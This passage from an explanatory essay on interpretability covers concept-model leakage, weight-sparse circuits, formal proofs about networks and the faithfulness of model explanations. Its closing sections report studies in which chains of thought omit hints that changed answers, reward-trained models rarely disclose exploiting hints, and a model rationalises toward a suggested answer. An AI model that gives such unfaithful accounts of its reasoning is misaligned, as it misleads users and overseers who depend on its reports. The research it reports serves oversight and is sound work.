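Rounding every score to yes or no removes the information held in intermediate values, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) reports that the learned concepts also did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A score can be accurate on the test data even when the network bases it on the wrong part of the picture.

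Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two measures, one for leaked information about the final answer and one for leaked information about other concepts. Leakage about the answer occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the network's score for it, and Y is the answer. I, the mutual information, is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. In the digit experiment the true values never varied, so the right-hand side is 0. An accuracy of 69 per cent on equal numbers of odd and even digits means the two scores together carried at least 0.11 of a bit about the answer, out of the one bit needed to answer perfectly.

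*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should not try to eliminate leakage, because most lists of concepts are incomplete. If the list leaves out scales, for example, a network that uses only the listed concepts can't reliably recognise reptiles, however well it learns the rest. The paper recommends allowing leakage but training the network to answer well when a person supplies all the true concept values, so that corrections still work.

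That is a sensible way to build a useful assistant for a radiologist, but it gives up something an auditor needs. A network can respond correctly when the clerk changes "high debt" and still use the district whenever nobody intervenes. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list prevents a full explanation with or without leakage. That is true, but a network without leakage would at least be unable to use the district.

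### Cutting most of the connections

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model needs, so Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI let the model learn its own concepts and restricted its connections instead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes how they set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand weights were nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

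The researchers trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else in the model frozen at its average value. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right continuation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task.

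One circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the quoted text. The main parts have 41 connections to the whole model, few enough for a person to check every one.

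The best evidence of understanding comes from another circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and takes a high average to mean a list within a list. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close only one bracket. The complete model failed in this way, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Reading the circuit revealed a fault that nobody had planted and that ordinary tests could easily have missed.

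Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in a forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. At a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both ability and readability, but the researchers could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3 has more than 25,000 times that many parameters. Barez and colleagues still describe keeping circuits readable at larger scales as a challenge in November 2026.

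*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) also questions whether the small circuits are real. Drori trained sparse models on children's stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. But the search for circuits could also find them for behaviour that the models did not have. The ordinary task is to continue a sentence with "he" after a male name and "she" after a female name. Drori replaced these words with "is" and "when", which make no sense as answers. The search still found about 30 units that gave the required word more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 units for the real task, apparently because it had produced the behaviour itself by choosing which units to remove.

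A second experiment used sentences with two names, in which the next word should be "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name also gives the right answer. That method fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81 per cent of such sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second name. Yet the search often returned a circuit that got nearly all of them wrong. Such a circuit would have given an auditor a clear and simple but false account of how the model works.

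Drori attributes the problem to the search, not to sparse training. Drori's decision to set removed units to zero may have made it worse. Freezing them at their averages, as Gao's team did, might have given more faithful circuits, but Drori chose zero because it gave smaller ones. With averages, even the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 units.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They switched a weight off, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this repaired at least 75 per cent of the damage and restoring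 the weight only elsewhere repaired at most 25 per cent. Rules that covered more than half the text did not count.

About 15 per cent of the surviving weights in Gao's model passed reliably. In Drori's pair of models, which have the same architecture and training text, the share was 9.6 per cent for the sparse model and 1.5 per cent for the ordinary one. Sparse training therefore clearly helps, but most of the surviving weights still have no reliable description. Some may have a meaning that a short rule about neighbouring words can't express. Even a rule that passes only describes when a weight matters, not what the weight does.

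Sparsity does not determine which circuit to report, either. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared a dense model with one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero, both trained on small logical proofs. The two models seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally ranked heads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random.

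It may take less compute to limit how many neurons are active, without restricting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer fire at a time. A language model given a description of a neuron could predict with 87 per cent accuracy whether it would fire. The accuracy was 60 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well, and guessing would score 50 per cent. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary one.

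Because these neurons are known and mostly readable, researchers can also use the model to test replacement networks. A transcoder recovered the neurons' output patterns better than a sparse autoencoder did, with an average similarity of 0.71 against 0.47 (1 is a perfect match), but neither came close to recovering all the patterns exactly.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should not accept opaque models for some decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining such models after the fact perpetuates bad practice and can do serious harm. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be as complicated as the model. A simpler one must be wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it doesn't know which. She also told Nautilus,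 a science magazine, "You could have many explanations for what a complex model is doing." The XOR networks support this, since they have thousands of valid interpretations.

Under her proposed rule, as reported in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), nobody should deploy a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Such a proof is rarely possible, and the paper acknowledges that the rule would ban nearly all black boxes from these decisions.

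The standard example in favour of readable models comes from a project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, recounted in Nautilus. The team wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home. They tried neural networks, which were the most accurate, and a method that produced readable rules. One rule recommended sending home patients who had asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the records was real, because the hospital sent such patients straight to intensive care, where they did so well that asthma appeared to lower the risk. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described the case in 2015, were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, but it would have been hard to find there.

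Doctors recognised the error because they could read the rule and knew something about asthma that it left out. Clancey's point applies here too. A readable rule lets an expert see what the system relies on, but the expert has to supply the reason for accepting or rejecting it. If the rule had concerned an obscure blood marker, the doctors might have read it and seen nothing wrong.

The usual reply to Rudin is that making a system readable makes it less accurate or limits what it can do. In Nautilus, Zachary Lipton points out that a model can learn from more features than any person could consciously consider, and that insisting on interpretability could hold it back. Some users accept the loss. An IBM researcher offered an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate rule-based model, and the company chose the rule-based one.

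### Where the cost falls

Making a model readable seems to lose the least accuracy on tables of records in which each column already means something. In a 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor. It predicted about as well as the opaque methods they compared it with, and a doctor could see the curve for asthma and correct it. Rudin's example is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts. A bank that bases its decisions on income and debt alone would have little justification for using a network that nobody can read.

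For images, how much accuracy a bottleneck loses depends on whether experts have already agreed on the concepts. Doctors grade arthritis by the same features that Koh and colleagues used, and on that task the bottleneck lost no accuracy. Its typical error was 0.418 of a grade, against 0.441 for an ordinary network, and one version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 features such as wing colour, the error rate was 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network and 19.9 per cent for the bottleneck. When the second half of the bottleneck learned from the true features instead of the network's scores, which leaves less room for leakage, the error rate was 24 per cent. Some of the better bottleneck's accuracy may therefore have come from information that its labels don't describe.

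A bottleneck can also improve accuracy when the training data contains a misleading shortcut. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own kind of background during training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63 per cent of the test images, and the bottleneck network misclassified 48 per cent. Features such as wing colour occur in many species and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for recognising them. But an error of 48 per cent suggests that the bottleneck network still relied heavily on the background.

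Making a network readable has the greatest drawbacks for general-purpose language models. The readable ones so far write children's stories or complete short pieces of code, and Gao and colleagues think that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. If Cammarata is right that most ordinary neurons are already readable, there is less reason to build sparse models. Gao's team has also begun to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translator between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The sparse model is therefore a new kind of replacement network, and an auditor would again have to check how closely it matches the original.

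## Can a claim about a mechanism be proved?

Drori's pronoun circuits often worked on the kind of sentence used to find them and failed on others. Any test on examples can miss such failures. A proof shows that a claim holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tested.

The simplest proof is brute force, which means checking every possible input. A computer can run a small network on every sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, since there are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 of them, but there are too many possible letters from loan applicants to check them all.

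When there are too many inputs to list, a proof has to cover many of them at once. The three-input unit from the beginning has weights 1.5, −2.0 and 0.5 and an offset of 0.1. If its inputs can lie anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, from 0.4 to 0.6, and from 0.1 to 0.3, the sum is lowest, at 0, when the first and third inputs are as low as possible and the second is as high as possible. It is highest, at 0.8, in the opposite case. These two calculations prove that the activation stays between 0 and 0.8 for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges. Formal verification programs calculate such limits layer by layer, most often to prove that slight changes to one particular network input can't change the network's answer.

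However, the limits become too wide. If the next layer subtracts this unit's activation from that of an identical unit, the result is always 0, but a program that uses only the two units' ranges gives limits of −0.8 and 0.8. If the program also used the fact that the units are identical, it would get exactly 0. Interpretability could help by supplying such facts.

### A shorter proof from a known mechanism

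Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a task small enough for brute force. They trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has a single attention head and no MLP. The claim to prove is a lower bound on accuracy over all sequences:

accuracy(M) ≥ C(M)

C is a program that reads the weights of a model M and returns a number. The proof consists of a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds M's true accuracy, whatever the weights are, and a record of running C on M. A proof is compact if C needs few arithmetic operations, so that the record is short. Because the argument holds for any weights, the guarantee is true even if the interpretation that inspired C is wrong, although it will then be weak.

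The researchers first studied one model with ordinary interpretability methods. Its attention head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. So the 50 gets more than 99 per cent of the attention in the sequence 50, 45, 45, 45, but only about 53 per cent in 50, 49, 49, 49. Copying is unreliable for the numbers from 0 to 6, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of those numbers.

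One way to shorten the proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the sequence 10, 20, 50, 12. If the model answers correctly when 50 and 12 appear with only copies of 10, and also with only copies of 20, it must answer correctly when 10 and 20 are both present. So C only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are 87,360 of these, each with a few variations in how often the numbers occur. C assumes the least favourable order.

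A still shorter proof uses more of the mechanism. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, C can group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume that each does as much damage as the worst of them. It then only has to go through pairs of largest and last numbers. These are the averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
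| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, with small numbers grouped | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models' true accuracy is in the first row. The shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy because they assume the worst about whatever they skip, so the last figure does not mean that the models get 30 per cent of sequences wrong. An ordinary circuit test replaces the unexplained parts of a model with their averages, whereas these proofs in effect replace them with the most harmful values they could take.

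The reduction in computation grows with the length of the input. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof based on three numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy.

Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models that matched the simple account more closely. The guarantee can therefore measure how good an interpretation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs this way because they favor accounts that are both accurate and simple.

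### Why small errors add up

The rule "larger numbers get more attention" describes the models' attention scores very well. The pattern it describes is about 600 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the scores. But the scores come from multiplying several tables of weights together. When the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

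The same thing can happen in a single layer. If 1,000 neurons each contribute an error of up to 0.01, the total error could be as large as 10. If the errors are independent and as often positive as negative, the total will typically be about 0.3. To use the smaller figure in a proof, someone has to show why the errors can't all add up in the same direction. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of this that a person could understand. They leave open whether the method can scale to large models, and argue that this depends largely on whether interpretability itself can.

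Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later extended the method to networks with an MLP layer in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The networks they studied combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which makes 14,400 possible input pairs. Two earlier groups had published different explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues used their own explanation to construct an idealised network. They then calculated the margin by which it scored the right answer above the others, and how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. The real network must be right on any input pair where the margin is too large for that difference to overturn.

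This guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks, and it ran three times as fast as brute force. With the earlier explanations alone, the researchers could not get a useful guarantee faster than by brute force. The proofs therefore gave a reason to prefer one published account over the others, which interventions had failed to do for the XOR networks. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55 per cent, which could mean that the account is wrong or that the calculation is too crude.

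*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) concerns networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had described the algorithm but not how the MLP carried it out. In the paper's explanation, the MLP performs a form of numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many thin slices. The paper supports this explanation with a formal proof.

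Another approach uses a network's weights to estimate its typical behaviour instead of proving a worst-case bound. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that does this more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center, which also funded Gross's project. Such a method might eventually help with failures too rare to appear in a sample. So far it works on untrained networks, and an estimate doesn't guarantee how a network will behave on a particular input.

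### Circuits that match the network over a range

In 2026 other researchers applied verification to circuits instead of whole networks. The usual search for a circuit removes units one at a time and keeps each removal if the output stays close to the original on some sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample with a proof. They accept a removal only if

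‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the range

Here f_G is the output of the network, f_C is the output of the circuit, and δ is the permitted difference. The range contains every image whose pixels differ only slightly from those of chosen images. The researchers join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input to check the condition. They then use a verification program, of the general kind that Ladner and Althoff used on stand-in networks, to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

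They tested this on small image networks of the kind used in an annual verification competition. The units were neurons in a network for handwritten digits, and filters (groups of neurons that look for the same pattern across an image) in the others. Circuits from the ordinary search often stopped matching the network within the range:

| Images | Ordinary circuits that hold over the range | Size, ordinary | Size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
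|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold over the range because the search rejects any that do not. More surprisingly, they needed only a few extra units. The ordinary search took less than a second. The researchers acknowledge that current verification programs cannot handle the most advanced models.

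Hadad and colleagues also proved a second property, concerning the units left out of the circuit. Researchers normally fix these units at zero or at their averages, and Drori's experiments showed how much that choice can matter. The new proofs cover every combination of values these units could have together on an image in the range. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test.

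Even a proved circuit with nothing to spare need not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, whose output always equals x₂. One circuit in it simply copies x₂. Another computes

x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂)

which also equals x₂. Neither circuit can lose a unit without failing. If x₁ were the applicant's district and x₂ whether her debt is too high, a proof would confirm that each circuit matches the network on every input, although one uses the district and the other does not.

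### A language model rebuilt for the proof

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), Neel Somani, an independent researcher, studies language models using a solver, a program that either proves a logical statement or finds a case that refutes it. In one experiment, a computer built a short rule for how a circuit keeps track of quotation marks, using a limited set of operations that Somani supplied. The rule matched the circuit on every example in the data set, but the solver then found a three-symbol input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which they gave different answers.

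Somani's largest system is a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 144 attention heads. Its task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Somani replaced parts of the model that are hard to verify, such as the step that rescales the residual stream, then looked for small circuits that were always right. A circuit with 17 connections failed on one of 512 new prompts. On a similar task with brackets, circuits that got every prompt right during the search failed on 9 of 256 new prompts, and after a second search they failed on 1 of 256. The only bracket circuit that got all the new prompts right used all 144 heads.

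Somani therefore built a circuit instead of finding one. Somani replaced the attention of two heads with short programs that choose which earlier token to read, and retrained only weights belonging to those heads. One of the two heads then proved unnecessary. That left a circuit with three connections, running from the token inputs to the first MLP, from there to the other new head, and from that head to the output. For 1,280 listed prompts, Somani proved that

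- the circuit chooses the right mark
- irrelevant content does not change the choice
- each connection is necessary for some of the prompts
- the choice stays the same if every number in the final residual stream shifts by up to 0.01.

A computer could establish the first three by running the prompts. The fourth covers infinitely many states, and a short formula settles it:

largest safe shift = lead / D

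The lead is the right mark's score minus the other mark's score. D is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights that turn the stream into the two scores. If the lead is 3 and D is 200, shifting each number in the stream by less than 0.015 cannot change the choice. The lowest value of this limit across the 1,280 prompts was about 0.015.

Somani notes that the proof applies only to the rebuilt model and does not show how the original closes quotations. It compares only the two marks, not the whole vocabulary, and the solver found a failure on an input outside the list. The rest of the model can also usually choose the correct mark without the circuit. When Somani switched off both new heads, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

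### A guarantee about the search

The circuit that a search finds also depends on the examples researchers give it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that small changes to the example set won't change the result. They run an existing search 1,000 times, each time deleting every example with probability p, and count how often each unit or connection appears in the circuit. Anything that appears in more than a share τ of the runs goes into the final circuit. With 99.9 per cent confidence, it would stay there after any r additions, deletions or replacements in the example set, where

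r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For image models the researchers normally used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. That gives a limit of 1.17 changes, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. With the same τ, a guarantee for 59 changes would require deleting 99 per cent of the examples in each run, which leaves few for the search unless the set is large.

Because the method only needs to run the search, it works on much larger systems than Hadad's does. Anani and colleagues applied it to standard image networks, including ResNet-101, and to GPT-2 Small. On three GPT-2 tasks, the certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary ones and had 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. In an image network's circuit for digital watches, the method kept units that respond to watch faces and dropped many that respond to hands and wrists.

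The certificate covers changes to the examples but doesn't show that the circuit matches the model. On a collection of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 was right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits 94 per cent, so the circuits can't be describing what the model does with those photographs. Each circuit was also scored only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score on crocodiles. A stable circuit can also be wrong because the examples share a bias. If all the bank's examples of high debt came from one district, replacing one of them would rarely reveal the problem. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

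### Deciding what to prove

Some researchers hope that proofs will eventually make powerful AI safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that people should rely on such systems only if there is a mathematical proof that the systems meet human requirements. They hoped that AI could help find the proofs and turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to reason about. In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification.

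One obstacle is scale. Gross and colleagues point out that engineers have formally verified very few large software projects, and none comparable to a large transformer. But even a much faster verifier would need a precise definition of what to prove. Gross and colleagues' method can in principle bound any precisely defined score, and "the largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but there is no agreed formal definition of "harmful" or "honest". Instructions for growing a bacterial culture may be harmless or dangerous depending on who reads them, so a definition of "harmful" based only on the text will sometimes be wrong. "Honest" could mean that a statement is true, or that it matches what the model represents as true, and the second definition requires a reliable way to read those representations. Developers could train a classifier to recognise harmful text and prove that a model never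 produces anything it flags, but they would still have to show that the classifier was right.

Even a word that looks easier to define, such as "discriminate", can have several formal definitions. "The bank does not discriminate by district" could mean that changing the district on the form never changes the answer. It could also mean that the bank refuses equal shares of applicants from every district, or equal shares of those who would have repaid. If incomes differ between districts, a network could satisfy the first definition and fail the second. Even with a correct proof that the network satisfies any one of them, people would still disagree about whether the bank was fair.

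To rule out hidden triggers, a guarantee has to hold for every input, not just on average. An accuracy of 95.3 per cent over 16.8 million sequences leaves room for almost 790,000 failures, and one is enough for a hidden trigger.

Supporters of formal proof can reply that many useful requirements are narrow enough to write down. The bank could require that the network never approves an applicant whose debt ratio is above 40 per cent, whatever the letter contains. Proving this would rule out any hidden phrase that gets such an applicant approved, and nobody would have to guess the phrase or define "hidden tendency". But the bank may not need a proof about the network to enforce a requirement this precise, because it can calculate the ratio separately and block any approval that breaks the rule.

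## When a system explains its answer, does it describe what it did?

A bank that can't trace its network's circuits or prove anything about them can still ask the network to explain its answers. Language models will explain any answer in fluent prose. It is hard to check whether the explanation describes the computation that produced the answer, because usually nobody knows what that computation was. Researchers at Anthropic have published a simple case in which they had traced enough of the computation to compare it with the model's explanation.

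### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along several paths at once. Researchers asked it for the sum of 36 and 59, then used circuit tracing to work backwards from its answer, 95. One path estimated the size of the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. Another path determined only the last digit. In that path, units that respond to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

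When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply gave the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

This reply is a good justification for 95, since anyone can check the steps, but it does not describe the mechanism the researchers found. The estimating path used the approximate size of each number as a whole, not its separate digits, so it did not carry anything into a tens column.

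The two methods also produce different errors. Someone who forgets to carry will get 85 for 36 + 59 but will get 31 + 52 right, because that sum has nothing to carry. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit can be off by ten on either sum. If it estimated 31 + 52 at 89, it would answer 93, the nearest number ending in 3, instead of 83. A person who believed the model's account would look for mistakes in sums that require carrying, and could miss this one.

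Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic "in its head". Nothing in that training forces the model's explanation to match its method. The model also produces the explanation in a separate computation, after the question and answer are already in the text. Another model given the same text could have written the same explanation without having done the sum.

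The traced account is also incomplete. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The researchers therefore can't rule out that something like carrying happens elsewhere in the model. But they did test the last-digit path, using a journal citation where the model relied on the same units to predict a year. When they replaced the units for 6 and 9 with units for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

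### Two devices that give the same sums

Justifying an answer and describing the mechanism that produced it settle different questions. One closed box might contain an adding machine with wheels that carry, and another a table of 10,000 stored sums, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The second box reads only the last two digits of each number entered. A tester who tries all 10,000 pairs will find no difference between the boxes.

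| Question | Adding machine | Stored table |
|---|---|---|
| Is 95 the right answer to 36 + 59? | Yes, as the carrying method shows | Yes, as the carrying method shows |
| What would have made the answer 85? | Entering 49 instead of 59 | Entering 49 instead of 59 |
| What does the box give for 136 + 59? | 195 | 95 |
| What happens if one part fails? | If the ones stop carrying, 4,500 of the 10,000 sums come out ten too low | If one entry is smudged, one sum is wrong |

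A person can justify 95, or say which change to the input would have produced 85, without knowing which device is in the box. But they need to know the mechanism to predict the untested sum or the effect of a fault. A shop whose prices are all below 100 could use either box to add two prices, but a shop with higher prices needs to know which one it has bought.

In a 2020 paper on transparency in complex computational systems, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a mechanism: knowing which algorithm a program follows, knowing how its code carries out the algorithm, and knowing what happened in a particular run. An attribution graph for 36 + 59 covers only one run, so to support the broader claim about how Claude adds, Anthropic's researchers recorded how the units behaved on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

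People's accounts of themselves have the same weakness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably had not caused those choices. Without lying, they could have given reasons that would make sense of such a choice, much as Claude gave a method that would explain the answer 95. Language models learn to explain themselves from text that people wrote, so a model's confident, sensible explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

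### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Claude explained the sum after it had answered. Many newer models write a *chain of thought*, a text that sets out their reasoning before they answer. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text can be part of how it reaches its answer, and people have more reason to trust it than an explanation written afterwards. Many people do trust it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against presenting chain of thought as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the papers it counted that used the technique, 16 of 42 on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems presented it that way.

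In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasoning includes everything that affects their answers. They put misleading cues into prompts, for example by arranging the answers in a pattern or attributing one of them to an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the stated reasoning did not mention them. A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that if two prompts differ only in the cue and lead to different answers, and neither chain of thought mentions the cue, then something outside the stated reasoning affected the answer. Similarly, if changing only the district changed the bank model's answer, and both explanations discussed only income and debt, the explanations would have left out a cause.

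In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied this design to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the answer, checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they disclosed this less than 2 per cent of the time.

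Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint, and every hint for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer. The five kinds that added text to the prompt changed the answer 10,276 times. Two automatic methods judged whether the reasoning had disclosed the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

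| The hint says that the answer is | Disclosed, according to Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| the one the model gave before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| what a Stanford professor believes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| what the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| in an answer key that someone obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
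| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. A text might mention the professor's view, say that it needs to be checked independently, and then give arguments for the same answer. The word search would count this as disclosure, but a judge could reasonably decide that the text presents the hint as irrelevant. The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed them 75 per cent of the time in Young's experiment, almost twice its rate in the earlier one, and Young notes that his more explicit hints may have raised the rate. Sonnet's figures for the 12 models ranged from 40 to 90 per cent and were almost unrelated to model size. We therefore can't assume that a disclosure rate for one model, or even one kind of hint, applies to another.

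The final answer a user sees may be less informative than the chain of thought. In a keyword search, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young takes this to suggest that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a customer who receives only the bank's final letter would learn about the hint much less often than an auditor who reads the full reasoning.

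*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that omitting a hint is not the same as giving a false account. Equating the two assumes that a network's computation can be fully described in steps, when any such description must leave things out. This is a fair criticism of calling every omission "unfaithful", but it helps the auditor very little, because she needs to know whether the district affected the answer.

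Some explanations omit the real cause of an answer and give a false one. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, examined an open model, OLMo-3, at successive stages of training. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model often derived the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the hint, and wrote that it was following the hint anyway. After the next stage, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to rework its argument until it reached the hinted answer, then present that answer as its own insight. The study covered one family of models and one set of questions, so the same stages may affect other models differently.

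Anthropic found something similar by tracing circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can't calculate the cosine of a large number directly. When the researchers asked for one and suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate step that would lead to it. For a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the circuit matched the steps the model wrote. Both written explanations looked like ordinary working, and the researchers could tell which one matched the computation only by tracing the circuits. But they already had a good idea of what they would find.

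### When the model needs the text

A model can copy a letter from a metadata tag without writing anything down, so these experiments used an influence that is easy to leave out. But Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a model can't work something out in a single pass through its layers, it has to work through the intermediate steps in its chain of thought, where a reader can see them.

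METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025). It used mathematics problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts. It then included a clue to the answer in the prompt, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues varied in difficulty. One was an exchange of emails about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The model had to work out the original length, 11, and add 4 to get the answer, 15.

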